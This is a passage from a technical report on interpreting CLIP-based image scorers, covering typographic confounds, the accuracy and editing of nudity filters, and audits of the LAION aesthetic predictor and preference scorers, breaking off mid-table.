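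The opposite error occurs when the images share a word. The shared word makes their CLIP embeddings similar, so a text feature looks coherent. Liu and colleagues printed words from a set of five on their images and tested how well clarity predicted which heads to suppress. The correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.17 in ViT-B/16 and from 0.28 to zero in ViT-H/14. When they measured similarity with DINOv2, which was trained without captions, the correlation stayed at 0.59 and 0.28, respectively.

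An auditor who discards features with low similarity scores may therefore lose those for watermarks and captions. A better check is to add text to images and see whether the feature's coefficient rises, then repeat the test with scrambled letters and blank patches. The added text should vary in style. Hufe and colleagues trained a linear classifier that perfectly separated ImageNet-100 images with and without printed text, but it missed many images with real writing because it had learned the look of the overlay.

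### What a scorer can do with the final embedding

The SAE and attention-head experiments change vectors inside the image encoder, but most scorers receive only the final embedding. These edits therefore require running the encoder and cannot be applied to stored embeddings. The edited embedding is the same size as the original, so an existing scoring head can accept it. That head was trained on unedited embeddings, though, so its scores need checking on images both with and without text. PickScore and HPSv2 use retrained encoders, in which different attention heads may carry information about written text.

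An internal dictionary can still indicate whether a feature would raise or lower a linear head's score. As in the study by Dreyer and colleagues, one can pass the feature's direction through the normalisation and projection, then multiply it by the head's weights. Finding the feature's coefficient on a particular image, however, requires the internal vector. In ViT-B/32, this vector can't be recovered from the embedding because the projection reduces 768 numbers to 512.

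Defense-Prefix changes the text embedding but not the image embedding. It could help a filter that compares images with stored words, but it does not help a trained aesthetic head.

The projection from Materzyńska and colleagues works on the final embedding. They trained a matrix that reduces the 512 dimensions of ViT-B/32 to 256. Training kept the embedding of a picture with added text close to that of the same picture without the text, and pushed it away from the embedding of the written string. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after the projection.

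| Test | CLIP embedding | Projected embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Object in an ordinary ImageNet picture | 56.7 | 50.4 |
| Object in a picture with added text | 33.0 | 40.6 |
| Finding the original of a picture with an added English word | 90.0 | 97.8 |
| Finding the string for a picture of an English word | 76.3 | 1.4 |

The projection removed nearly all of CLIP's ability to match written words with text, but it lowered performance on ordinary pictures by 6 points, far more than the edits inside the encoder did. Text and objects seem to share directions in the final embedding. After the projection, adding text to a picture still lowered object accuracy by about 10 points, perhaps partly because the letters covered some of the picture.

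A linear head could use such a projection without changing the stored embeddings. If P is the orthogonal projection onto the directions to keep, then v·(Pz) = (Pv)·z for head weights v and embedding z, so P can be applied once to the weights. This ignores any rescaling of the embedding, and a separate test is needed to check whether the corrected scores agree with people's judgements.

Dictionaries of the final embedding may not distinguish a written word from the thing it names. SpLiCE, for example, picked up the text on a shop sign, but it uses the same entry for both, so a coefficient on "pizza" can come from a pizza, the written word or both. The embedding alone isn't enough to tell which. If the original image is available, blurring the text and decomposing the image again shows how much of the coefficient depended on the writing.

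## Nudity and sexual content

A small error in a CLIP-based score can determine whether a safety filter shows an image to a user. Sexual content is also a hard case for sparse dictionaries because people often remove it when they assemble vocabularies and image collections, so a dictionary can lack the concept the filter is meant to detect.

### How accurately CLIP-based filters detect sexual images

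Qu and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion's filter, which compares images with stored texts, and two filters with trained heads, MultiHeaded and LAION's NSFW detector. To collect test images, they searched the web collection LAION-5B and Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated pictures, with 158 keywords for unsafe content and labelled the results by hand. The table gives F1 scores for sexual images. For comparison, it includes NudeNet, a nudity detector that doesn't use CLIP, and GPT-4V, a general vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2023.

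| Classifier | Method | Web images | AI-generated images | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion filter | stored texts | 0.833 | 0.727 | 0.785 |
| MultiHeaded | linear head | 0.692 | 0.815 | 0.757 |
| LAION's NSFW detector | non-linear head | 0.783 | 0.678 | 0.738 |
| NudeNet | own image network | 0.650 | 0.596 | 0.624 |
| GPT-4V | answers a written question | 0.866 | 0.827 | 0.847 |

If precision and recall are equal, an F1 of 0.785 means the filter misses about one in five sexual images and about one in five of its flags is wrong. The test is harder than everyday use in one respect, because even the safe images came up in searches for unsafe content. The labels are also uncertain, since agreement between the annotators was 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also counted painted nudes as unsafe, although they call that an open question, so part of the measured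 error is disagreement about what a filter should flag.

The filter with stored texts had the highest overall score of the three CLIP-based classifiers. Its directions come from words, so CLIP's text embeddings of sexual terms must point in a useful direction among image embeddings. This is encouraging for a dictionary made of words, as long as it includes sexual terms.

Qu and colleagues attribute much of the difference in performance between web and AI-generated images to the classifiers' training data. MultiHeaded was trained on AI-generated images and LAION on real ones, and each did better on the kind it was trained on. However, the Stable Diffusion filter has no trained head and still scored 0.106 lower on AI-generated images, so CLIP itself or the filter's fixed thresholds must account for some of the difference.

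### A dictionary without the word

Bhalla and colleagues removed captions marked as not safe for work before they counted words for SpLiCE's vocabulary. Words with innocent uses could still get in, and some related words did, including "swimwear" and "bra", which SpLiCE found in CIFAR100. But a term that appears mainly in sexual captions is unlikely to be among the 10,000 most frequent words. Without that term, SpLiCE has to describe a nude picture with related words or leave the content in the residual.

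Most of a filter's score can disappear in this way. Suppose a picture's embedding has a component of 0.5 along the direction for "nude", which the dictionary lacks. The nearest available word is "lingerie", whose direction has a cosine of 0.6 with "nude", and everything else in the picture is perpendicular to both. The best coefficient for "lingerie" is then 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. This explains 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 of the filter's score of 0.5 and leaves 0.32 in the residual. In general, the nearest word explains a share of the score equal to the square of its cosine, here 36 per cent. SpLiCE's sparsity penalty reduces this share further. A penalty of 0.2 lowers the coefficient to 0.1 and the explained part to 0.06.

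The auditor would see "lingerie" on the list for a picture that contains none. They might conclude that the filter flags underwear, but only weakly.

Adding "nude" to the dictionary fixes this example. With the same penalty, SpLiCE gives "nude" a coefficient of 0.3 and drops "lingerie". Refitting without the penalty restores the full 0.5. The obvious words to add are the filter's stored concepts.

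The fit may still divide the content among "nude", "naked" and "topless", and a coefficient on "nude" could come from that word written on a poster. A trained head may also depend on visual evidence that none of these words captures.

In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) criticise SpLiCE's vocabulary for leaving out unsafe terms, because nobody can find and suppress a concept that is missing from the vocabulary. They instead use ConceptNet, a multilingual collection of 1.35 million concepts that includes such terms. Using the same number of words per description, they reconstructed directions inside CLIP more accurately with ConceptNet than with SpLiCE's 15,000 entries. A list 90 times as long would probably be more accurate even without the unsafe terms, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much those terms contribute.

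An SAE learns its directions from images, so adding words to the vocabulary can only rename the features it already has. If its training images included almost no nudity, no feature for nudity will have formed. Even if they included some, the feature may not reappear when the SAE is retrained, as often happens with rare concepts. In MSAE, which takes its candidate names from SpLiCE's vocabulary, even a good nudity feature could get a neighbouring word as its name, or no valid name.

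A developer could fill a gap in the features themselves by retraining the SAE on a collection that includes nudity, or by training a linear probe on labelled images and adding its direction to the dictionary by hand. Either way, someone has to collect and label the images that the original developers left out.

### Subtracting nudity from a prompt

Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, chose training data that was likely to involve nudity. They trained an SAE on I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts from real users that tend to produce inappropriate images. The SAE took as input the vector for each word or word fragment at layer 10 of 12 in Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder, which is a CLIP model. It had 3,072 features and kept the 32 most active for each input during training.

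Kim and Ghadiyaram do not look for a single nudity feature. They write a list of nine words and phrases, such as "naked", "nude" and "topless", and pass it through the text encoder and then the SAE's encoder. The resulting coefficients together represent nudity. With x for the representation of a user's prompt and c for that of the word list, the edited prompt is

x′ = x + λ D E(c)

where E is the SAE's encoder, D is its dictionary and λ sets the strength. A negative λ subtracts the concept. For this step they switch off the rule that keeps only 32 features, because they found that it discards information needed for removing the concept and preserving image quality. The edit can therefore involve many more features than the sparse descriptions the SAE learned to produce.

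NudeNet detected nudity in 17.8 per cent of the images generated from the I2P prompts. With λ = −0.5, the share fell to 0.36 per cent. The best earlier method in the comparison reached 0.45 per cent, or about four more images out of 4,703.

On captions of everyday photographs from COCO, the edit modestly worsened two automatic measures of image quality and prompt match. The Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far generated images as a group differ from real ones, rose from 16.7 to 18.7. The CLIP score for the match between image and prompt fell from 31.3 to 30.8. In a study with 22 participants and 50 pairs of safe images, people preferred the edited image 44.7 per cent of the time and the original 44.9 per cent.

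The figure of 0.36 per cent is probably optimistic. Kim and Ghadiyaram trained the SAE on the same prompts they tested it on, and the layer, dictionary size and strength they used gave the lowest nudity rate on those prompts. NudeNet also makes errors. Qu and colleagues measured an F1 of only 0.596 for its classifier on AI-generated images, although NudeNet also includes a separate detector for exposed body parts, which may perform differently.

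The experiment edits the generator's representation of a prompt and doesn't test a scorer. The method also wouldn't transfer directly to a scorer, because the term λ D E(c) doesn't depend on the user's prompt and so shifts every prompt by the same amount. Apart from any rescaling, subtracting the same vector from every image embedding would change only a linear head's intercept and leave the ranking of the images unchanged. An edit that corrects a scorer has to remove more from images that contain more of the concept. This requires accurate coefficients for individual images, which Concept Steerers never uses.

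### Editing the weights of CLIP

Gentile and colleagues look for unsafe concepts in the weights of CLIP's image encoder instead of its outputs. Their method, SITH (Semantic Inspection of Transformer Heads), analyses the matrix that determines what information an attention head copies from one position to another. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits this matrix into separate channels:

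W = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

In channel i, the head measures how much of direction uᵢ its input contains, multiplies the result by the singular value σᵢ, and adds that much of direction vᵢ to its output. The last four layers of OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 have 16 heads each and 64 channels per head, or 4,096 channels in total.

SITH describes each output direction vᵢ with five ConceptNet entries. It first projects vᵢ into the space that images share with texts and corrects for the modality gap as SpLiCE does. It then picks the entries one at a time, favoring those that resemble both the still unexplained part of vᵢ and the entries already chosen, which keeps the list coherent. The method needs no record of how the heads respond to images, so Gentile and colleagues call it data-free, although the modality gap correction uses a mean embedding computed from the CC12M image collection.

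A language model, GPT-5-mini, then rates every five-entry list from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (extremely unsafe). Its instructions list seven kinds of unsafe content: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. Gentile and colleagues switch off channels rated 4 or 5 by setting their singular values to zero. For channels rated 3, they set the singular value to −1, so each channel pushes the image embedding away from the direction it used to add.

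The method therefore inverts the doubtful cases but only switches off the clearly unsafe ones. The instructions to GPT-5-mini give "blood", "hospital", "doctor" and "surgery" as an example of a list that should score 3. A surgery channel would then push pictures of operations away from surgery, which could be harmful in a medical application.

The five entries for each channel also describe only one end of it. If an input has a negative component along uᵢ, the head writes the opposite of vᵢ. Switching off a channel labelled as sexual therefore removes whatever that opposite represents too.

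The test uses ViSU, a dataset in which each safe image and caption has an unsafe counterpart. Given a query, the model should rank the matching safe item among its top ten results from a pool that also contains unsafe items. The table shows the percentage of queries for which it did so. Safe-CLIP is a 2023 method that retrains the encoders.

| Query | Unedited OpenCLIP | After SITH's edit | Safe-CLIP |
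|---|---|---|---|
| Safe caption | 75.1 | 74.5 | 69.2 |
| Safe image | 77.0 | 77.3 | 73.9 |
| Unsafe caption | 29.3 | 29.5 | 46.3 |
| Unsafe image | 38.9 | 40.4 | 62.3 |

The edit barely reduced performance on safe queries, but it improved performance on unsafe ones by only 0.2 and 1.5 percentage points. The edited model outperforms Safe-CLIP on safe queries, as Gentile and colleagues point out, but so did the unedited model, and Safe-CLIP started from a different CLIP model. The experiment does not compare the edit with random edits, so a gain of 0.2 points is hard to interpret. ViSU covers 20 kinds of unsafe content, so the results do not isolate nudity.

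The same method worked much better on Waterbirds, a test in which many birds appear against the wrong background. Switching off the channels for backgrounds and locations raised accuracy from 73.5 to 82.7 per cent, while switching off equally many channels at random lowered it to 72.0. So SITH can find channels that matter when the late attention heads handle a concept in separate channels. Unsafe content may be spread more widely, for instance across earlier layers or the feed-forward layers between the attention layers, which SITH does not edit. The text encoder is also unedited, so it still represents unsafe captions as before.

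### Retraining the encoders

Safe-CLIP fine-tunes CLIP's encoders on ViSU's 169,000 groups, each containing a safe image, its caption, an unsafe image and its caption. One part of the loss pulls the embeddings of the unsafe image and caption towards those of their safe counterparts. Another keeps the embeddings of safe inputs close to those from the original CLIP.

*SafeR-CLIP* (Yousaf, Fioresi et al., 2025) attributes much of the resulting loss in general ability to poorly matched pairs. For example, one of ViSU's groups pairs a caption about a gun on a table next to a child with a caption about a cake on a table next to fruit. Safe-CLIP pulls the gun caption towards the cake caption and away from all other safe captions in the batch, including better matches. Poor pairing also affects the test of SITH, because a model can fail to find the cake for a query about a gun and still return something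 safe.

SafeR-CLIP instead redirects each unsafe item to the safe caption that the original text encoder places closest to the unsafe caption. For an unsafe image embedding z with unsafe caption embedding t and nearest safe caption embedding t̂, one term of the loss is

log(1 + exp[cos(z, t) − cos(z, t̂)])

The loss is small when the image is closer to the safe caption than to the unsafe one, and it does not push other safe captions away. Training begins with the most similar pairs and adds harder ones later.

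Yousaf and colleagues also built a test set, NSFWCaps, with 1,000 groups whose safe and unsafe captions match each other more closely than those in ViSU. The table gives percentages, and its second column shows CLIP after further training on only the safe pairs from ViSU.

| Test | CLIP | Safe pairs only | Safe-CLIP | SafeR-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot accuracy, average of 11 datasets | 74.3 | 67.3 | 52.2 | 60.2 |
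| Unsafe caption finds safe image, ViSU | 2.8 | 2.0 | 14.5 | 27.9 |
| Unsafe image finds safe caption, ViSU | 5.5 | 6.6 | 23.8 | 24.6 |
| Unsafe caption finds safe image, NSFWCaps | 3.8 | 4.6 | 35.4 | 79.5 |
| Unsafe captions among results for real nude images | 94.1 | 93.7 | 13.0 | 10.7 |

Retraining changes CLIP's response to unsafe content far more than SITH does, but it also reduces accuracy much more. SafeR-CLIP recovers 8 of the 22 points of accuracy that Safe-CLIP lost, leaving it 14 points below the original. About half of that loss also occurs when the training includes no unsafe material, so that half comes from further training on a narrow dataset rather than from removing concepts. The very large gain on NSFWCaps calls for some caution because Yousaf and colleagues selected the dataset's pairs for similarity, which favors a method that redirects to the most similar caption.

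Both methods move the embedding of a nude image towards that of a harmless scene, so a safety filter that received these embeddings would flag fewer nude images. The same change could be useful for making an aesthetic or preference scorer indifferent to nudity, since a nude picture would score about the same as its harmless counterpart, but it would not make the scorer discourage nudity. Yousaf and colleagues tested retrieval, classification and generation, so the effect on a scoring head trained on the original embeddings is unknown. The loss of general accuracy suggests that the head would need retraining.

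### Preference scorers that increase nudity

A scorer that favours nudity can do harm even when nobody asks for sexual images. Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, tested this with ordinary prompts such as "a photo of a Black female holding a cellphone". They used image generators that turn random noise into a picture in a single step. They scored each picture, adjusted the noise in the direction that would raise the score, and generated again. The generator did not change, so the scorer determined how the picture changed from one round to the next.

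They measured sexual content in two ways before and after this optimisation. A classifier rated each picture as neutral, low, medium or high, and they counted everything above neutral as not safe for work. They also calculated what share of the visible person was bare skin on the body.

PickScore caused the largest increases. It raised the share of pictures classified as not safe for work by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Exposed skin increased 2.3 times as much for women as for men. In some examples, a clothed woman gradually lost her clothes or took a sexualised pose as the score rose. ImageReward and the LAION aesthetic predictor showed a similar gap between women and men with one of the three generators, SD-Turbo.

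The count includes mildly suggestive pictures. A classifier that flags women more readily would exaggerate the gap, but the skin measurement makes it unlikely that this explains the whole difference. The generator also contributes, since the increase with PickScore varied between generators and reached 25 points with one. All the pictures were synthetic, which is the relevant case for a scorer that guides an image generator, but findings of this kind do not always hold for photographs. For example, Xu found that the LAION aesthetic predictor strongly favoured darker skin on generated faces but slightly favoured lighter skin on real ones.

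Pick-a-Pic, the collection of user choices used to train PickScore, is a plausible source of the problem. Magid and colleagues cite an earlier study that found child sexual abuse material in the collection. They measured how the scores behave but did not decompose the embeddings, so they do not identify which concepts are responsible.

PickScore is a scaled dot product of the image and prompt embeddings, so it is possible to check directly whether nudity raises the score. Someone could estimate a nudity direction d from labelled pictures in PickScore's own embedding space, then compute its dot product with the embedding of "a photo of a woman holding a cellphone" and with that of the same prompt for a man. A positive value would mean that adding nudity raises the score for an innocent prompt. A larger value for the woman would account for part of the gap that Magid and colleagues found.

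*Neutral Reward Filtering for Fair Offline-to-Online Diffusion Alignment* describes a correction of this type for perceived demographics. A linear probe estimates the demographic directions in a CLIP-based scorer's features, and a projection removes them before the scorer computes the reward. Removing the gender directions would not necessarily stop the scorer from rewarding exposed skin, because nudity can have a separate direction. A developer could fit the same kind of probe to nudity labels, but then nudity would not affect the reward for any picture, even when the user's prompt rules it out.

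## Aesthetic scores

An aesthetic scorer learns from people's ratings of pictures, whereas a nudity filter starts from a known concept. These ratings can depend on a picture's subject, colours or sharpness, or on the taste of a few raters. The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor is a good test case for a decomposition because its code is public and two audits have measured which pictures it scores highly.

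### A head that reduces to one direction

Developers treated beauty as a direction in CLIP's space from early on. The developer RiversHaveWings (2021) fitted a linear regression from CLIP embeddings to the average ratings of photographs and used its direction to make generated images more attractive. LAION's first aesthetic predictor was also linear. LAION also averaged the embeddings of the images in each score range, and users of an image search could add one of these averages to their query to get more attractive results.

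*LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes the second version, which both audits examined. This version takes the 768-dimensional embedding from OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and predicts how much people would like the image, on a scale from 1 to 10. Schuhmann tried several heads, with and without activation functions (the non-linear steps between layers). Heads with ReLU activations had slightly lower errors, but Schuhmann chose a linear head because its ranking of web images looked better.

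The published code matches this account. In IQA-PyTorch's *Source code for pyiqa.archs.laion_aes_arch*, five layers turn the 768 numbers into 1,024, then 128, 64, 16 and 1. The ReLUs after the first four layers are commented out, so they don't run. The only other operation is dropout, which switches off random units during training and does nothing when the finished model scores an image. A demo on Hugging Face has the same layers and loads a weight file with "linearMSE" in its name. Hugging Face's *CLIP+MLP Aesthetic Score Predictor* names the same file as the model behind a sorted display of LAION-5B's 2.37 billion images with English captions.

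With Wₖ and bₖ for the weights and offsets of layer k, the score of an embedding z is

s = W₅(W₄(W₃(W₂(W₁z + b₁) + b₂) + b₃) + b₄) + b₅ = v·z + b

where v is the product W₅W₄W₃W₂W₁ written as a vector, and b collects the offsets. The head has 927,969 parameters, but 769 numbers are enough to reproduce every score.

This predictor's linear score therefore splits exactly into concepts and a residual, as described at the start of the report. Each concept then has the same effect in every image, so black and white cannot raise the score of portraits and lower the score of food pictures unless CLIP represents those combinations separately. Dictionaries for ViT-L/14, including MSAE's, already exist, so the calculation needs no new training.

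Not every copy of the predictor is linear. The project files that camenduru copied into *improved-aesthetic-predictor* include one with "reluMSE" in its name. If a program loads that file and uses the ReLUs, the layers do not collapse into a single linear map, so an auditor has to check which weights a product uses.

### Whose ratings the predictor learned

*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) used code repositories, a blog post and an unlisted video to trace the predictor's training data to three collections.

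| Collection | Images | Average ratings per image | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 photographs | 210 | members of an online photography contest |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions (SAC) | 146,372 generated images | 1.2 | 294 AI enthusiasts |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 web images | 1.5 | 18 AI enthusiasts |

The 50 most active volunteers gave 87 per cent of the SAC ratings, and most images in the two smaller collections have a rating from only one person. AVA has many more raters, but they judged each photograph as an entry in a themed contest. Taylor and colleagues note that AVA's creators found that contests with negative themes, such as fear, tended to get lower scores. A head trained on those scores may give a picture a lower score because its subject is frightening. LAION collected the logo ratings to improve the predictor's scores for images with lettering, so the head probably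 also has some weight along CLIP's text directions.

LAION used the scores to select training data. According to Schuhmann, 600 million images scored 5 or higher, and the developers of Stable Diffusion trained its first version on them. Only 625,000 scored 6.5 or higher. Researchers also use the predictor to judge generated images, sometimes by counting how many exceed 6.5. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) tests the predictor as a source of training signals for inpainting, the task of filling in missing parts of a picture. It uses the predictor's scores to choose preferred and rejected training examples from a set of candidate images.

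Others no longer trust it. Baidu's *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) says that it gives AI-generated images disproportionately high scores because such images make up about a third of its training data. Baidu trained its own aesthetic model to filter images for its generator.

### Which pictures pass the threshold

Taylor and colleagues first examined the 1.2 billion captioned images that LAION had released with scores of at least 4.5. For each of a set of identity terms, they compared how often it appeared in captions above 6.5 with how often it appeared in the whole collection. Their measure, pointwise mutual information, is

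PMI = log [ P(term and score ≥ 6.5) / (P(term) × P(score ≥ 6.5)) ]

A positive value means images with the term pass the threshold more often than average. "Woman" and "women" had the highest value, while captions that mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people were more likely to fall below the threshold.

Several things could produce this association between scores and captions. Half of the images above 6.5 came from 25 websites, many of them sites where photographers and artists show or sell their work. If portraits on those sites more often show women, the predictor could produce the association by giving higher scores to the lighting and style of portraits, without giving any weight to gender. It could also respond to women directly. A decomposition suits this question because it gives separate contributions for "woman", "portrait" and whatever features the style activates. Only about 2.5 per cent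 of captions above the threshold mention women, so the analysis would need images that people have labelled.

The art collections have better labels. Taylor and colleagues scored 81,444 works from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly Western art from the last two centuries.

| Genre or style | Median score | Works | Share scoring 6.5 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscape | 5.97 | 4,602 | 11.7% |
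| Portrait | 5.90 | 14,112 | 4.9% |
| Landscape | 5.87 | 13,358 | 3.8% |
| Nude painting | 5.45 | 1,923 | 0.2% |
| Abstract painting | 4.94 | 4,968 | 0 |
| Impressionism | 5.89 | 13,060 | 4.9% |
| Realism | 5.87 | 10,733 | 5.9% |
| Cubism | 5.50 | 2,235 | 0.5% |
| Pop Art | 5.05 | 1,483 | 0.1% |

Two painters of Paris streets, Édouard Cortès and Antoine Blanchard, have 376 works above the threshold. If WikiArt files these as cityscapes, they make up 70 per cent of the cityscapes above it, and the other cityscapes pass about as often as landscapes do. The medians are safer evidence, and those for landscapes and abstract paintings differ by 0.93 points, a large gap compared with the steps of 0.25 between most of LAION's subsets.

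Impressionist paintings score as high as realist ones, so a recognisable subject seems to raise the score more than photographic accuracy does. Taylor and colleagues, however, conclude that the predictor favours realism. Nude paintings score well below other pictures of people, so these scores would not have predicted the increase in exposed skin that Magid and colleagues saw when the predictor guided a generator.

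Only 177 of 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York scored 6.5 or higher. They included 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints, and none came from the departments for African, Islamic, Egyptian or ancient West Asian art. Those departments hold many objects such as vessels and sculptures, so the audit cannot show whether the scores favor Western and Japanese art or favor flat pictures over photographs of objects.

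### Changing one face at a time

Comparisons between different pictures always leave other explanations open. In an audit from August 2026, Xu instead changed only the skin lightness in each picture, raising or lowering it by 5, 10 and 15 points on a standard scale. The pictures were 210 photographs of real faces and 54 faces from the image generator SDXL. The audit covered the LAION predictor, PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward, a preference scorer built on a different vision-language model, BLIP. The three scorers that need a prompt all received "a photo".

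The fidelity index and the asymmetry summarise how scores change relative to the original. The fidelity index is positive if both lightening and darkening lower the score. The asymmetry is negative if darker versions score higher than lighter ones. Xu also used each scorer to pick the best of four candidates and measured how far the chosen skin tone differed from that of a random choice, in degrees on a dermatological scale where lower means darker. Each table cell gives the result for generated faces and then for real ones. An asterisk marks values that were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

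| Scorer | Fidelity index | Asymmetry | Shift in chosen skin tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION predictor | −0.005* → 0.074 | −0.211 → 0.032 | −26.1° → 0.2°* |
| PickScore | 0.256 → 0.088 | −0.051* → −0.008* | −5.2° → −3.2° |
| HPSv2 | 0.001 → −0.001 | −0.003 → 0.002 | −14.3° → 4.3° |
| ImageReward | −0.019* → 0.012* | 0.014* → 0.016* | −0.2°* → −1.3°* |

The LAION predictor scored generated faces much higher when their skin was darker. On real faces this effect reversed and almost disappeared, and the main effect was a lower score for any change. Xu therefore calls this a fidelity preference and attributes the generated-face result to how SDXL renders different skin tones. The 54 generated faces are also much less varied than the real ones, since they came from only nine combinations of scene and random seed, each rendered in six skin tones.

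The fidelity preference does not hold across all scorers. PickScore shows it too, but the effect in ImageReward is too weak to establish. HPSv2's scores change very little, which Xu interprets as near-insensitivity. But the scorers use different scales, and HPSv2's choices among four candidates still shifted by up to 14 degrees, so the small changes may partly reflect a narrow range of scores.

Xu tested whether the penalty was specific to skin by applying the same lightness change to everything except the skin. The LAION predictor's penalty was 0.81 times as large as for the skin change, and PickScore's was 1.22 times as large. Neither ratio differed significantly from 1. Blurring the whole image lowered the LAION predictor's score about six times as much as changing the skin did. Strong blur raised PickScore's scores, and an image generator trained on those scores could exploit this.

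A similar test of body shape failed. Narrowing or widening the torso lowered the scores from three scorers, but the scores followed the amount of distortion in the picture and had almost no correlation with body width. Xu concludes that this kind of edit cannot be used to measure a preference for body shape.

The linear head allows a further conclusion about the LAION predictor. Let z₀ be the embedding of the original face, z₊ that of a lightened version and z₋ that of an equally darkened one. The average change in score is

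v·[(z₊ + z₋)/2 − z₀]

If CLIP encoded lightness along a straight line in equal steps, the bracketed term would be zero, and any score lost by changing lightness in one direction would be gained by an equal change in the other. A lower score in both directions must therefore come from how CLIP's embedding changes with lightness. The lightened and darkened images may both gain the same component, such as a general sign of alteration, or each may gain its own, such as overexposure or underexposure. In either case, the head would give these components negative weights. Decomposing the embeddings of the original and the two altered images could show which explanation is right. It could also explain the reversal between generated and real faces, which must come from the embeddings because the head is the same for both.

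A decomposition should recover these results from the audits: scores for landscapes and abstract art differ by nearly one point, blur lowers scores substantially, and changes in lightness lower them slightly.

### Concept directions from labelled examples

Liu and Wagemans (2026), in *From Concepts to Judgments*, come closest to such a decomposition, but they build a new scorer instead of explaining an existing one. They start from a list of aesthetic attributes, such as the rule of thirds, a guideline for placing the subject off-centre. For each attribute of photographs, they take the 100 pictures that people rated highest and the 100 rated lowest. They then separate the CLIP embeddings of the two sets with a support vector machine, which finds the boundary with the widest margin between two groups. The vector cᵢ perpendicular to that boundary is the concept direction.

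The value of concept i for an image with embedding z is

fᵢ = (z·cᵢ) / ‖cᵢ‖²

and the predicted score is b + Σ wᵢfᵢ. The weights come from a regression on people's ratings, with a penalty that can set some of them to zero. Unlike SpLiCE's coefficients, the concept values can be negative, so a picture can lose points for poor light. The sparsity also concerns the weights of the scorer, whereas the values fᵢ are usually all non-zero.

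Liu and Wagemans then hold this part fixed and train a second predictor on its errors. The second predictor is an ordinary linear regression on the whole embedding, and its output is not expressed in named concepts. They report the correlation between predictions and people's scores, where 1 is perfect, rather than a percentage of correct answers. Each cell gives the rank correlation, then the linear correlation.

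| Dataset | Concepts | Concepts only | With second predictor | Linear regression on CLIP alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AADB (10,000 photographs) | 11 attributes | 0.697 / 0.701 | 0.745 / 0.748 | 0.740 / 0.745 |
| PARA (31,200 photographs) | 9 attributes | 0.803 / 0.828 | 0.877 / 0.901 | 0.872 / 0.903 |
| LAPIS (11,723 artworks) | 33 styles and genres | 0.805 / 0.800 | 0.817 / 0.815 | – |
| BAID (60,337 artworks) | the 33 from LAPIS | 0.380 / 0.340 | 0.502 / 0.482 | 0.435 / 0.443 |

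For AVA, where they reused the photographic concepts, Liu and Wagemans call the combined model competitive but give no figures.

Eleven concept directions explain 89 per cent as much variance in AADB's scores as a regression on all 1,024 dimensions, and nine explain 84 per cent as much in PARA's. Both datasets supplied the labels for their own concepts. It would help to know how well eleven random directions do. The loss is much greater on BAID, where the concepts come from another collection. BAID's scores also come from votes in themed contests, so they partly measure popularity and how well a work fits the theme.

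The second predictor is more powerful than its description as a supplement suggests. Both parts are linear in z, so together they amount to

s = (Σ wᵢcᵢ/‖cᵢ‖² + u)·z + constant

where u is the second predictor's weight vector. Since u can be any vector, the combined model can represent exactly the same scores as a plain regression on CLIP, whatever the concepts are. That is why the last two columns nearly agree for photographs. The advantage on BAID must come from the way the models were fitted. The combined accuracy is therefore no evidence for the concepts, and only the column for concepts alone tests them.

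In one AADB example, the intercept was 0.538, the concepts raised the prediction to 0.673, and the second predictor raised it to 0.792, close to the true score of 0.800. Vivid colour, colour harmony and the rule of thirds had the highest concept values. The second predictor, which doesn't use named concepts, contributed nearly half of the total increase.

### How far to trust the weights

On AADB, interesting content had the largest weight, followed by emphasis on the subject and colour. Symmetry and repetition had little weight. On PARA, composition had the largest weight, followed by light and colour, and liking for the content had only a small weight. By contrast, *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) reports that liking for the content and willingness to share the picture influenced both human and AI ratings more than composition,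 light and colour did.

One possible reason for the disagreement is that each weight in Liu and Wagemans's model applies to a CLIP direction rather than to the attribute itself. If CLIP represents an attribute poorly, its direction will be a noisy measure and get a small weight, even if people care about the attribute a lot. When attributes are related, their combined effect can also be divided among their weights in many ways with little change in the predictions. The size of a weight also depends on how widely the concept's values vary, so the concept with the largest weight is not always the most important.

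The concepts are supervised, in that people chose the list and labelled the examples. This gives each direction a much firmer meaning than an SAE feature gets from its nearest word, but the method cannot discover an influence that nobody listed. Eleven photographic attributes would not reveal that a scorer responds to watermarks or to the gender of the person in the picture. The directions can also pick up unintended content from the labels. If the 100 best examples of the rule of thirds are mostly landscapes, the direction will partly represent landscapes. If people who like a photograph tend to rate all its attributes generously, every direction will partly represent how much people like the photograph, which would fit with all eleven weights on AADB being positive.

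The LAION predictor's low scores for abstract paintings match the tastes of some groups of people but perhaps not others. In LAPIS, the weights for minimalism and abstract works were among the lowest and those for flower paintings and realism among the highest, in line with the taste of its human raters. Pop Art also ranked near the top in LAPIS, whereas it ranks near the bottom with the LAION predictor. On BAID, abstract expressionism had the highest weight of all.

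### Attributes with and without a name

A word list can express properties that captions often mention. For example, the lists of Bhalla and colleagues include "blackandwhite bw" and "macro shot". SAEs can capture other properties. *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images* describes SAE features of CLIP image embeddings for image borders and stylistic effects.

Captions are a poor source for much of the remaining information about aesthetic scores. *Using Multimodal Deep Neural Networks to Disentangle Language from Visual Aesthetics* (Conwell, Hamblin and colleagues, 2024) used linear regressions to predict the average beauty ratings of 900 photographs. It reports the share of the variance explained, excluding variance due to inconsistent ratings.

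| Input to the regression | Variance explained |
|---|---|
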